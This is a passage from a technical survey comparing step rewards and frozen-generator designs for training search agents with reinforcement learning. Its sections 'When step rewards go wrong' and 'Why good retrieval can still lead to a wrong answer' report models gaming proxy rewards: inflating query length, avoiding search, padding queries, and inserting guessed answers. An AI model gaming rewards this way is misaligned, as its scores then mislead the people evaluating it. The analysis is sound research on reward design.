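AutoRefine rewards intermediate steps but doesn't assign credit to each one separately. After each search, the model writes short notes on the evidence it found. According to *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the reward combines the F1 score of the answer with a score for whether the notes contain the correct answer, and GRPO applies the total to the whole attempt. In that paper's comparison on the 3B base model, AutoRefine averaged 0.405 EM over the seven usual question sets, against 0.312 for Search-R1. The notes may explain part of that gain, since Search-R1 doesn't write any.

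*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar reward, based on the overlap between the search results and the correct answer and accumulated over the searches. Search Wisely instead sets a condition on the model's confidence, which Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoSearch* as a threshold used to reward high-certainty search decisions. The condition seems to act on the reward for the attempt, which would make this another step reward that doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

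*InfoAgent* (2025) describes a more cautious version. A failed attempt can earn a bonus for recalling intermediate facts, which the team already had from constructing the questions, but only a correct answer can earn the highest score. With a heavily weighted bonus, the reward curve was about 0.2 higher because failed attempts earned the bonus, so the increase isn't evidence that the agent answered more questions correctly.

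ReasonRAG and SWiRL both use step credit, evaluating each step separately. ReasonRAG estimates a step's value by simulating continuations from it, and prefers steps that reach the answer by a short path. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* that such estimates are very noisy without many samples. SWiRL has a language model judge each step, which avoids the simulations but makes the reward depend on the judge.

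### StepSearch

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. For each question, it needs a list of the documents required and examples of good search queries, so the researchers started from MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions come with simpler sub-questions. GPT-4o rewrote these into coherent sub-questions with answers and proposed several search queries for each. The researchers sent the queries to sources including Google, Bing and a copy of Wikipedia, and kept each query that returned valid results from at least half of the sources.

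At the end of an attempt, the model receives a reward equal to the F1 score of its answer plus a weighted score for how well its queries match the reference queries. For each sub-question, the software finds the closest wording match between any of the model's queries and any reference query, then averages the match scores over the sub-questions. The query-matching score measures intermediate steps, but the model receives it only as part of the single final reward.

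Each search also earns a reward of its own, equal to its information gain minus a redundancy penalty. Let n be the number of documents the question requires. For required document i, let cᵢ be its greatest similarity to anything the current search returned, and mᵢ its greatest similarity to anything from earlier searches. Then

information gain = (1/n) × Σ max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0)

redundancy penalty = documents already seen / documents returned

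The similarity measure, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones.

Suppose a version of the Le Guin question requires two documents, the article on the novel and the biography. If the first search matches them at 0.8 and 0.1, its information gain is 0.45. If the second search matches the biography at 0.9, it adds 0.8 for that document and nothing for the other, which averages to a gain of 0.4. But if one of the three passages it returned had already appeared, a penalty of 0.33 reduces the reward to 0.07.

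The penalty can easily outweigh the gain. The gains in an attempt add up to at most 1, because no document's similarity can exceed 1, but each fully repeated search subtracts another 1.

StepSearch places each search's reward on the last token of that search round, and the final reward on the last token of the whole output. PPO calculates each token's advantage from the rewards from that token onward, so the reward for the second search can raise the advantage of both queries, but not of the answer that follows. In attempt 3, the good searches would receive their rewards, but the wrong answer would get no credit from them.

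Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained StepSearch on 19,000 MuSiQue questions, while Search-R1 was trained on 170,000 from NQ and HotpotQA. The fairest comparison is on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, because neither system trained on them. With 3B base models, StepSearch led by 9.1 and 15.2 points. At 7B its leads were 3.5 and 3.7 points, and Search-R1 was 5.2 points ahead on HotpotQA, which was part of its training data.

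Sun and colleagues later reran both systems on six question sets, three of them general. StepSearch averaged 35.3% to the other system's 32.9% at 3B, but 41.9% to its 46.8% at 7B. The two systems were still trained on different questions, so the 7B result doesn't show that step rewards hurt the larger model.

The experiments that keep the training data fixed are more informative. This table averages the published EM scores of the base models over the four multi-hop question sets:

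| Rewards used | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.180 | 0.322 |
| Answer and query match | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Answer and redundancy penalty | 0.190 | – |
| Answer and information gain | 0.298 | – |
| Answer, query match and redundancy penalty | – | 0.340 |
| Answer, query match and information gain | – | 0.315 |
| Answer, information gain and redundancy penalty | 0.300 | 0.357 |
| All four | 0.294 | 0.362 |

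Step rewards helped at both model sizes, but the contribution of each reward differed. At 3B, information gain accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the penalty added almost nothing. At 7B, adding information gain without the penalty was slightly worse than leaving both out. The query-matching score, which needed the GPT-4o queries, made little difference once the other step rewards were in place, so those queries can probably be omitted with little loss. Information gain still requires data on which documents are correct.

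### Measuring progress by the correct answer's probability

Most recent methods avoid those labels by using the model's own probability of writing the correct answer. If that probability rises after a search, the search probably helped. They need only the correct answer as a label, which ordinary outcome rewards also need.

Wang, Dai and colleagues call their method IGPO. At each turn, the software measures the logarithm of the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it had to answer then, averaged over the answer's tokens. The reward for turn t is the increase:

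gₜ = log π(correct answer | turns 1 to t) − log π(correct answer | turns 1 to t − 1)

Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of a one-token answer from 1% to 2% earns the same reward, about 0.69, as raising it from 40% to 80%. A search that makes an unlikely answer only slightly more likely can therefore earn a substantial reward.

IGPO normalises the gains and the final rewards separately within each group. Each turn's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, as in the last column of the attempt 3 table. This credit applies to everything the model wrote in that turn, including its reasoning. The software measures all the turns in a single pass, which added less than 0.02% to training time.

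With a 7B model searching the live web, IGPO averaged 60.2 F1 over seven question sets, compared with 51.9 for GRPO and 51.5 for PPO under the same training settings. The gain over GRPO was larger with a 3B model, where IGPO scored 48.9 and GRPO 32.3. Training with the information-gain reward but no final-answer reward gave only 53.5 at 7B and 34.6 at 3B, so combining the two rewards worked much better than using either alone.

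IGPO also learned faster per token of training data. One likely reason is that it can learn even from groups in which every attempt fails, because some searches still bring the model closer to the answer than others. This helps weak models most, because they fail more often.

#### Rewarding only the query

IGPO's reward covers everything in a turn, so if the model reasons its way to the answer and then runs a useless search, the search shares the credit. Liang and colleagues try to isolate the query's contribution by comparing the answer's probability given the real search results and the model's notes on them with its average probability given three random sets of results and notes from other questions. An empty context would be a simpler baseline, but it would also be shorter, and using it gave an average score 2.7 points lower.

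Their system, IG-Search, adds the resulting gain to the advantage of the query's tokens only:

advantage of a query token = A + 0.3 × gain / number of tokens in the query

Here A is the ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose the second Le Guin query has six tokens and a gain of 2. Each token receives an extra 0.1, so its advantage goes from +1 to +1.1 in attempt 1 and from −1 to −0.9 in attempt 3. Training still discourages the query in the failed attempt, but the two updates no longer cancel. When all the attempts fail, A is zero and the bonus is the only signal.

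IG-Search averaged 0.430 EM with the 3B base model, and removing the information-gain reward lowered this to 0.403. IG-Search's training steps took about 6.4% longer than AutoRefine's, but this is still much faster than simulating continuations.

#### Changing the measure or the rollouts

If Φ measures progress and each step's reward is the change in Φ, the rewards along an attempt sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The model can't increase this total by lowering Φ and then raising it again, because the negative reward for the drop cancels the positive reward for the recovery. Potential-based reward shaping uses this idea to add feedback without changing which policy is best, provided Φ has a fixed value at the end.

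*TIPS* applies potential-based shaping, using the correct answer's likelihood under a separate teacher model as the potential. *IGPO* also starts from the change in the correct answer's likelihood between turns, but it then subtracts the group's average gain from every turn, so its rewards are no longer potential-based. This subtraction is why the author search scored −1 in the attempt 3 table even though it made progress.

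Some researchers keep the information-gain reward and change the rest of the algorithm. *A²TGPO* (2026) adjusts clipping for each turn. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partial searches to continue, so the attempts form a tree and more of a fixed search budget goes to promising branches.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty over clusters of meanings instead of the answer's probability, and rewards a search for reducing that uncertainty. On its own, such a reward can also favor a search that returns a misleading page, because that page can make the model more certain too.

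### GiGPO

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps without a step reward. It finds states that several attempts at the same task reached, and compares what happened after each action taken there. An action's advantage is its attempt's ordinary group advantage plus a second advantage calculated among the actions taken from the same state. A discount factor favours actions that led to success sooner.

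In an online shop, for instance, one attempt might open the wrong item, go back to the results and then open the right one. Another might go to the next page and never find the right item. GiGPO uses only the final outcomes to rank opening the right item first, opening the wrong one second and going to the next page last.

This wouldn't help much with the Le Guin group. Attempts 1 and 3 made the same two searches, so the comparison still gives each query one success and one failure. If the software recognises that both attempts then reached the same state, GiGPO can compare their answers and further penalise "Columbia University". But it has no separate measure of search quality, so it can't identify attempt 3's searches as good.

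Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7B model, it raised the success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 90.8% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to as much as 75.2% on WebShop. These are strong results for a method that changes only how credit is assigned. But when no states recur, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. More than 65% of ALFWorld's states recurred during training, and open-ended search may offer fewer exact matches because small differences in wording produce different results.

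Liang and colleagues include GiGPO in their question-answering comparison. Its 3B instruct version averaged 0.421, just below IG-Search's 0.430. GiGPO's average depends heavily on Bamboogle's 125 questions, where it scored 0.641 and IG-Search scored 0.424. On the other six sets, GiGPO averaged about 0.384 and IG-Search about 0.431. GiGPO's Bamboogle result differs so much from the rest that it may reflect a difference in testing.

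### AutoSearch and unnecessary searches

More searching isn't always better. Sun and colleagues had untrained models make a fixed number of searches before answering. On Natural Questions, a 14B model was close to its best after one search. On Bamboogle it improved up to the third search and then got worse. The best number of searches also depended on the model. A 7B model did best on Bamboogle with two searches, while a 3B model was still improving at the largest number tested.

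AutoSearch finds the right number of searches separately for each attempt. After every search, it prompts the current model to answer using the results so far. Let d be the number of searches made when the model first answers correctly. Each search up to that point receives a reward of about 0.4/d − 0.05, and each unnecessary search after it receives −0.1. If the model never answers correctly, each search receives 0.025 to encourage further searching.

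The reward is thus 0.35 for reaching the answer in one search and 0.30 for reaching it in two (0.15 for each search). A third, unnecessary search would reduce the total to 0.20. A separate quality reward depends on any change in the trial answer's F1 score from its previous best, and a base reward covers the final answer, correct formatting and avoiding repeated retrieval.

In attempt 3, AutoSearch would probably give the good searches very little reward. If the model misread the biography in its trial answer, the software would mark the search as not yet having found enough. StepSearch would reward the same search because it compares the retrieved text with the right document. IGPO might reward it too, since reading the biography could make "Radcliffe College" more likely even if "Columbia University" remained the more likely answer. A step reward that depends on the model's answers is easy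 to obtain, but the model's reading mistakes affect it.

AutoSearch averaged 44.3% EM over six question sets at 3B, compared with 32.9% for Search-R1's base model. At 7B the gap was only 48.0% to 46.8%, but AutoSearch averaged 1.27 searches per question instead of 2.36. Removing the efficiency reward from the 3B system lowered accuracy by just one point but raised the average number of searches from 1.36 to 3.28, so the reward's main benefit was to reduce searching.

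### When step rewards go wrong

Any step reward is a proxy for how much the step helps answer the question, so training can raise the reward without improving the answer. In one example from IG-Search, Liang and colleagues stopped dividing the bonus by the length of the query, so each extra token increased it. The model learned to write abnormally long queries, and its average score fell from 0.430 to 0.408.

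Penalties caused a bigger problem. A query received a negative score if the real search results made the correct answer less likely than random ones did. At full strength, these penalties taught the model to avoid searching, and the average fell to 0.391, lower than with no information-gain reward. Liang and colleagues therefore multiply negative scores by 0.1. Removing the penalties completely also did worse than reducing them, so some penalty for bad queries seems useful.

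A reasonable query can receive a negative score. In one example from IG-Search, the model is asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed. It can already answer correctly (1889), and it searches for the completion year. The results also mention 1887, when construction began, which makes the model slightly less confident in 1889 than random documents do, so the search scores −0.24. IG-Search ignores scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to avoid such cases, and removing this filter lowered the average to 0.416.

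*CIGPO* (2026) shows that attempts can also earn reward without producing a useful answer when they break the required format. Across 3,972 attempts, total information gain averaged 4.06 for correct answers, 2.97 for attempts that broke the format, and 2.10 for wrong answers in the right format. The gap between correct and wrong answers is encouraging, but it could partly reflect easier questions, where both the information and the correct answer are easier to find.

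Wang, Dai and colleagues argue that IGPO isn't subject to reward hacking, because training on information gain alone did as well as GRPO. This shows that the reward didn't collapse in their experiments, but it doesn't rule out exploits with a different model or longer training.

#### Searches that pay off later

The first Le Guin query identifies the novel's author. This may barely change the probability of "Radcliffe College", even though the next search depends on knowing the author. A reward that counts only the immediate change can undervalue the query, or even penalise it if the first results mention other colleges.

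IGPO partly addresses this by including later gains in each turn's credit. IG-Search adds only the query's own gain, so it is more exposed to the problem. On multi-hop questions, however, its trained model's first searches had a mean gain of 0.91, compared with 0.68 for second searches and 0.31 for third searches. This makes a general bias against first searches unlikely, but they may still get too little credit on individual questions where they only become useful later.

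*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a more explicit solution, in which the agent records useful facts as it goes and the software rewards each one for the progress it brings. The software then sends a fraction α of that reward back to the search that found the fact. With α at 0.8, a reward of 0.5 would be split into 0.4 for the search and 0.1 for the step that recorded the fact. The search therefore gets credit even if the agent records the fact later, but a fact that proves useful only after further searches could still get too little credit.

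### Does it matter where the credit lands?

Step rewards could help mostly because they measure something new, while crediting each step separately adds little. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding up all of AutoSearch's rewards and giving GRPO only the total. To their surprise, GRPO performed about as well as PPO with rewards at individual steps. The two runs differed in more than where the rewards were placed, because the algorithm changed too, but the result suggests that step credit wasn't essential. AutoSearch also averages fewer than two searches per question, so there is little credit to divide.

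IG-Search, by contrast, provides evidence that placement matters. Giving the information-gain bonus only to query tokens produced an average score of 0.430. Including the model's reasoning before the query lowered this to 0.422, and spreading the bonus over all the model's tokens lowered it to 0.413. With no bonus, the score was 0.403. The bonus therefore added about one point even when spread over all tokens, and restricting it to the query added another 1.7 points. GiGPO's results on household tasks and shopping also suggest that placement can matter a great deal when attempts have many steps.

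Step rewards should help most in the longest search attempts, but these experiments barely cover such attempts. IG-Search allowed five searches per attempt and IGPO allowed ten turns, far fewer than ASearcher. Bathys did well on BrowseComp without step rewards, so they aren't necessary for strong long-range search, although they might reduce the training needed to learn it.

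## Training a searcher beside a frozen generator

With step rewards, one model usually does both the searching and the answering. Module-level training, as Lin and colleagues call it, separates the two tasks. Reinforcement learning trains only one component, usually the searcher, which writes the queries and may also select documents. A second model with fixed weights, the frozen generator, writes the answer. The search engine usually stays fixed too.

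The reward may still depend on the frozen generator, so the searcher can lose reward when the generator misreads a passage. Training can teach the searcher to fetch passages that this particular generator reads correctly, such as one that lists Le Guin's two degrees separately.

One practical reason to train a separate searcher is that commercial search products such as Baidu's commonly rely on a large frozen model for their answers, as Mei, Yang and Chen (2025) point out in *AI-SearchPlanner*. Training a small searcher is much cheaper than retraining the large model, and it is possible even when that model's weights are secret.

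The two components can share one model. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes a planner and an answer-writer that use the same model of 8 billion weights, each with its own adapter, a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning updates the planner's adapter first and then the answer-writer's, so each stage trains one module, although both have changed by the end.

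### Rewards for retrieval alone

The simplest reward for a searcher scores only what the search engine returns, not the final answer. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a 3B model this way. The model reads a question or a research topic, reasons briefly and writes a single query. It can't search again after seeing the results, so it is a query rewriter rather than a full search agent.

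In their hardest test, the input describes a medical research topic, and the targets are the studies cited in a published review of that topic. The reward depends on recall, measured as the share of those studies that appear in the first 3,000 results. The reward is 5.0 for recall of at least 70%, falls in steps to 0.1 at 5% recall, and is −3.5 below that.

DeepRetrieval reached 65.1% recall on PubMed and 63.2% on ClinicalTrials.gov. The best earlier system, a 7B model fine-tuned on reference queries from GPT-4o and human annotators, reached 24.7% and 32.1%. DeepRetrieval evidently found queries through trial and error that the reference set did not contain. Without reasoning before the query, its recall fell to 51.9% and 53.3%, and the model learned to pad its queries, in one case repeating "ovarian atrophy" many times.

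The reward measures only what a query retrieves, so the searcher can learn queries that a person would be unlikely to write. For the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed", an ordinary keyword search returned pages about unemployment. DeepRetrieval wrote a query resembling a logical formula, with Ron Dennis mentioned four times, and his page came first, probably because the repetition gave his name more weight.

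The gains also depend on the retriever. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, DeepRetrieval raised a keyword engine's ranking score from 44.2 to 66.4. The score of a vector-based retriever already trained on FEVER rose only from 82.5 to 84.1. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, the keyword engine's score rose by only 2.0 points, which is unsurprising because DeepRetrieval writes one query and can't build on its first result.

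*ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to conversations. If someone asks who wrote *The Dispossessed* and then asks "Where did she study?", a search engine can do little with the second question alone. The model rewrites that question to make sense without the conversation, and its reward depends on how high the correct passage ranks in the search results. The reward falls from 2 for first place to 1 for tenth and 0 for hundredth. Output in the wrong format gets −0.1.

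The long scale matters because Zhu and colleagues train with GRPO, which learns from differences within a group. Suppose four rewrites put the correct passage at ranks 4, 12, 60 and 200. MRR@3, a standard retrieval measure, gives 1 divided by the passage's rank if it is in the top three and 0 otherwise. All four rewrites would score 0, so the group would provide no training signal. If the new reward falls linearly between its fixed points, the same rewrites earn 1.67, 0.98, 0.44 and 0. The new reward beat the standard measures in all of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons.

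Before reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues have the model generate rewrites from a few examples, then fine-tune it on those that lead the retriever to rank the correct passage first. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. On TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that switch topics, the untrained 3B model had an MRR@3 of 19.2 out of 100 with a vector-based retriever. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 22.2, reinforcement learning alone to 49.2, and the two together to 51.4.

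With keyword search on QReCC, another set of conversations, the trained model's rewrites scored an MRR@3 of 56.5, against 39.8 for human rewrites. The model had become very good at getting the correct passage into the top few places, which carry the largest rewards. But the human rewrites got the correct passage into the top 100 more often, 98.5% of the time against 88.1%.

*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho et al., 2026) extends this to several rewriting steps, so the model can respond to the search results. The reward depends only on the ranking from the final rewrite, so training needs labels for relevant passages but no reference answers.

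### Why good retrieval can still lead to a wrong answer

A retrieval reward can differ from what the generator needs. When DeepRetrieval trains on ordinary questions, its reward depends on the rank of the first passage that contains a correct answer, and any rank from one to five earns the full 5.0. A generator given only the top three passages would not receive a passage ranked fifth.

A passage can also contain the answer without supporting it. One TriviaQA question asks what number Star Trek film was called The Wrath of Khan, and the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two". A passage about almost anything could contain "two". For the Le Guin question, a history of Radcliffe College would count as a success even if it never mentioned Le Guin.

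Training can make this problem worse by teaching the model to guess. Jiang and colleagues call it knowledge injection when a model puts an answer from memory into its query. If the model guesses "Radcliffe College" and searches for it, the results will almost certainly contain those words, and the reward doesn't depend on whether they confirm the guess. Jiang and colleagues give two estimates of how common this is, 22.1% and 33.4% of queries on Natural Questions, and 41.5% and 56.9% on TriviaQA. When they removed the guessed answers from the queries, most of DeepRetrieval's improvement on TriviaQA disappeared, but its performance on Natural Questions stayed fairly strong.

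Even when the searcher retrieves the right evidence, the generator can misread it or be misled by another passage. A reward based only on retrieval can't reflect either mistake.

Retrieval rewards can still improve answers considerably. *s3* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) gave DeepRetrieval's results to a frozen Claude 3 Haiku, which answered an average of 52.3% of questions correctly across six question sets, compared with 44.1% for plain RAG using the same keyword search engine.

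### s3: rewarding the searcher for the generator's answer

The s3 team, which overlaps with DeepRetrieval's, wanted a reward that reflects whether the documents are useful to the generator. They trained a 7B searcher with PPO. It works in a loop:

1. The software searches with the original question, so the searcher starts with the same kind of results as plain RAG.
2. If those results aren't enough, the searcher writes a new query.
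3. The search engine returns passages, eight in the main version, and the searcher selects up to three.
4. The searcher either declares the search complete or writes another query, up to a limit of three turns in the main version.
5. The software gives the question and the selected passages to the generator, which writes the answer.

In one example, the question asks for the year of a film about the inventor of a type of solar house built partly from old tires. The first search identifies the house as an Earthship. The searcher then searches for a film about the Earthship's inventor, finds *Garbage Warrior* and stops. The generator correctly answers 2007 from these passages, but with plain RAG's passages it replies that they don't give a year.

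#### Gain Beyond RAG

The reward compares the generator's answers with and without the searcher's help:

Gain Beyond RAG = accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with plain RAG's documents

Each accuracy is 0 or 1, so the reward is 1 if the searcher turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

In training, however, only two of these values can occur, because Jiang and colleagues removed every question that the generator could already answer with plain RAG. This cut the set from 169,615 questions to 70,286. For every remaining question the second term is 0, so the gain equals the accuracy of the generator's answer. The searcher therefore trains on an ordinary outcome reward and a harder set of questions, although the name suggests a new kind of reward.

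Even without the filter, the subtraction would probably have made little difference, because plain RAG's score is the same for every attempt at a given question. If plain RAG had answered the Le Guin question correctly, subtracting its score of 1 would have changed the four attempts' rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 1 to 0, −1, −1 and 0. The group's mean would also have fallen by 1, so GRPO's advantages would have stayed at +1, −1, −1 and +1. PPO doesn't use a group mean, but its value model can learn to predict from the question how much will be subtracted.

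The filter matters because it concentrates training on questions where a better search might help. It may also have drawbacks. The searcher trains only on questions the generator couldn't answer correctly from the opening search, so it gets little practice at recognising when that search was enough. It also never loses reward for getting a question wrong that plain RAG would have got right. These drawbacks don't seem to have been serious in s3's tests, since s3 beat plain RAG on all six general question sets.

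With Claude 3 Haiku as the generator, s3 averaged 58.9%, compared with 51.1% for plain RAG using the same vector-based retriever. It needed only 20 training steps, or about 2,400 questions. It also beat DeepRetrieval by 6.6 points, but this doesn't show how much answer rewards improve on retrieval rewards, because DeepRetrieval used a weaker search engine and could search only once. Compared with plain RAG on the same search engine each used, DeepRetrieval gained 8.2 points and s3 gained 7.8.

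#### Selecting documents and starting with the question

Jiang and colleagues also removed the selection step, the opening search with the original question, or both. This table averages their accuracy scores over the six question sets, for searches that return eight, five or three passages:

| Version | Eight passages | Five passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full s3 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
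| No selection | 58.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| No opening search | 55.1 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Neither | 58.3 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

(The paper gives two different scores for the full eight-passage system on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 52.4 and 55.1. The table uses the lower one, and the higher one would raise the average to 59.3.)

Selection had almost no effect on average accuracy. Accuracy rose on MuSiQue but fell on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the searcher may have discarded passages the generator could have used. The main benefit was that the generator read 2.6 to 4.2 times fewer tokens.

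Removing the opening search lowered accuracy by two to four points when the searcher also selected documents, and by at most about one point when it did not. The opening search may therefore protect against a poor first query from the searcher. If the searcher starts with such a query and keeps only three passages, it can lose evidence that a longer, messier context would have preserved.

#### Scoring a generator that can't adapt

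The choice of accuracy measure made a larger difference. The main version of s3 first checks whether a reference answer appears anywhere in the generator's response, and if not, it uses a language model to judge the response. Exact match is much stricter because it rejects a correct name inside a full sentence.

| Measure used as the reward | Six general sets | Five medical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge only | 59.6 | 77.3 |
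| Text check, then judge | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Text check only | 57.1 | 74.3 |
| Exact match | 50.5 | 70.3 |

With exact match as the reward, s3 did slightly worse than plain RAG on the general sets. Search-R1 trained successfully with the same measure, and the frozen generator probably explains the difference. Search-R1 could learn to give short answers in the expected form, but the searcher in s3 can't change how the generator writes, so it often gets no reward for a correct answer because of the wording. Human annotators checked 1,000 answers. Of those they considered correct, only 15.8% passed exact match, while 96.4% passed the combined measure.

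The text check can pass a wrong answer, since "not true" contains "true". Jiang and colleagues therefore removed yes-or-no and true-or-false questions from the training set. A response that hedges by naming both Radcliffe and Columbia would also pass. If the reward trained the generator, it might learn to list several possible answers. Freezing the generator reduces this risk, although the searcher could still learn to choose documents that encourage hedging.

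The main drawback of an answer-based reward is the computation it requires. The generator has to produce an answer for every training attempt, and sometimes the judge has to grade it as well. On the same hardware, one training step took 5.7 minutes for s3 and 1.3 minutes for DeepRetrieval. Training s3 for only 20 steps kept the total computation low, but may have been too short to get the best results. When Jiang and colleagues continued training one version to 300 steps, its accuracy improved on most of the question sets.

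### AI-SearchPlanner: adding process and cost

Mei and colleagues also use PPO to train a 7B searcher, which they call a planner. Their frozen generator is Qwen3-32B. At each turn the planner either sends one or more queries to the search engine or hands over to the generator.

In s3, the searcher can influence the answer only through the documents it passes to the generator. AI-SearchPlanner gives the generator the planner's whole trajectory, including its reasoning, so the planner can help by working out the answer itself as well as by finding evidence.

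#### The outcome reward

The outcome reward depends on whether the generator answers correctly with the planner's help, and whether it could have done so without it. Let s be 1 if the answer after planning is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let b be 1 if the generator can answer correctly either from memory or with plain RAG, and 0 if both fail. Then

outcome reward = 0.5 + s − 0.5b

This gives four cases:

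| Without the planner | With the planner | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 + 1 − 0 | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 + 0 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 | 0 |

If the generator can't answer the Le Guin question on its own, a successful search earns a reward of 1.5 and a failed one earns 0.5. If it can, they earn 1.0 and 0. In both cases, success earns one point more than failure.

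#### The process reward

The frozen generator also grades the search itself, for up to 0.5 more. Its instructions are to deduct points for repeated searches, queries that are too broad or contain unclear references (such as "its price"), and stopping at the wrong time.

One of Mei and colleagues' examples shows why a separate grade could be useful. The question asks for the county of a city that borders the capital of the state where the politician Levi Casey was born. The planner correctly finds South Carolina and its capital, Columbia, but never finds a bordering city and looks up Columbia's own county instead. The generator then answers "Richland County", which happens to match the reference answer. Since the generator had failed without the planner, this attempt would earn the full outcome reward of 1.5. A good process grader could deduct some credit for the skipped step, though a model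 that accepts the faulty reasoning when it answers may also accept it when it grades.

Removing the process reward lowered average accuracy over seven question sets from 0.597 to 0.588. The loss came from multi-hop questions, while accuracy on the three general sets rose slightly.

#### The price of another search

The last part of the reward favours short searches:

cost reward = max(0, 1 − turns/5) + max(0, 1 − queries/10)

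The software multiplies this by a coefficient α and adds it to the other rewards. One turn with one query gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and two turns with one query each give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the second turn reduces the total reward by 0.3α. The planner can't raise its reward by not searching, because an attempt with no search or no call to the generator loses a full point.

| α | Average accuracy | Average turns |
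|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.597 | 2.26 |
| 0.005 | 0.606 | 1.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 1.76 |
| 0.125 | 0.510 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.510 | 1.00 |

A very small penalty cut the number of turns by about a sixth without reducing accuracy. The result with a penalty of 0.05 is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy rose from 0.568 to 0.640 on the small Bamboogle set but fell by about one point on average across the other six datasets.

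When α was 0.125 or higher, the planner searched exactly once for every question. Accuracy on the general questions hardly changed, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it fell from 0.565 to about 0.38. Mei and colleagues present the table as a trade-off between accuracy and cost, which seems right for low values of α, but the drop to a single search is harder to explain as a sensible trade-off.

At α = 0.125, a second turn with one query subtracts 0.0375 from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. Leaving aside the process reward, another search increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about four percentage points. On HotpotQA, which was part of the training data, the version with α = 0.05 averaged 1.86 turns and scored 0.657, while the single-turn version scored 0.564. The extra searching would have added about 0.09 to the expected reward, minus a penalty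 of roughly 0.03. The planner seems to have stopped making searches that would have increased its reward, which suggests that training got stuck on a simple strategy.

### A puzzling ablation

Another experiment by Mei and colleagues points to the same problem. When they removed the comparison with the generator's unaided answers, leaving only s as the outcome reward, average accuracy fell from 0.597 to 0.506. They take this as evidence that the comparison helps.

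It is hard to see how the term could matter so much. The rewards with and without it differ by 0.5 − 0.5b, which is 0.5 if the generator fails without the planner and 0 if it succeeds. As with s3's subtraction, this difference is the same for every attempt at a given question, so removing the term doesn't change how possible searches rank for that question. The term does make success on a hard question worth more than success on an easy one, but the planner doesn't choose its questions.

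The scores on individual question sets suggest an explanation:

| Question set | Full reward, α = 0 | No outcome gain, α = 0 | Full reward, α = 0.25 (one turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| PopQA | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.564 |
| HotpotQA | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.560 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.565 | 0.375 | 0.380 |
| MuSiQue | 0.355 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
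| Bamboogle | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.416 |

The planner trained without the outcome gain scored within 0.007 of the single-turn planner on all seven sets. Mei and colleagues don't report how many turns it took, but it probably also stopped after one search, because two planners that searched differently would be unlikely to have such similar scores on every set.

The untrained planner supports this reading. It averaged 0.547 overall and scored 0.528 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it could already handle many multi-hop questions. Training without the outcome gain made it much worse, even though correct answers still earned a higher reward and searching carried no penalty. A collapse during training would explain this better than a flaw in what the reward measures.

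The outcome gain could still have helped indirectly. PPO's value model starts out inaccurate, so adding a constant to some rewards can change the early updates even if it doesn't change which search is best. The difference could also have been due to chance. Running each version several times and counting the turns would help separate these explanations.

The evidence that training itself improved the planner is stronger. The three versions with α between 0 and 0.05 scored between 0.597 and 0.606, at least five points above the untrained planner, and all still searched more than once when the question required it.

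## End-to-end training compared with a frozen generator

In theory, freezing the generator cannot raise the best score a system could reach, because it rules out any gains from training the generator. The best-known comparisons still favour the frozen generator, but much of its advantage is explained by differences in search procedure, metric and model size, which few experiments control for.

### Why training both should be at least as good

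Let θ be the searcher's weights, φ the generator's weights, and J(θ, φ) the average reward they earn together. If φ₀ is the original generator, then

max over θ and φ of J(θ, φ) ≥ max over θ of J(θ, φ₀)

The left side can't be smaller, because leaving the generator at φ₀ is one of the options it includes.

Search-R1 uses the same weights to search and to generate answers, so training can't change the searcher while keeping the original generator. Its best possible score can therefore be lower than that of a separate searcher trained with a frozen generator. Suppose a model has only two possible settings of its weights, A and B, and starts at A. Using A for both jobs scores 0.50, searching with B and answering with A scores 0.60, and using B for both scores 0.45. Training a separate searcher with the generator frozen at A can reach 0.60, but a model that uses the same weights for both jobs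 can't exceed 0.50.

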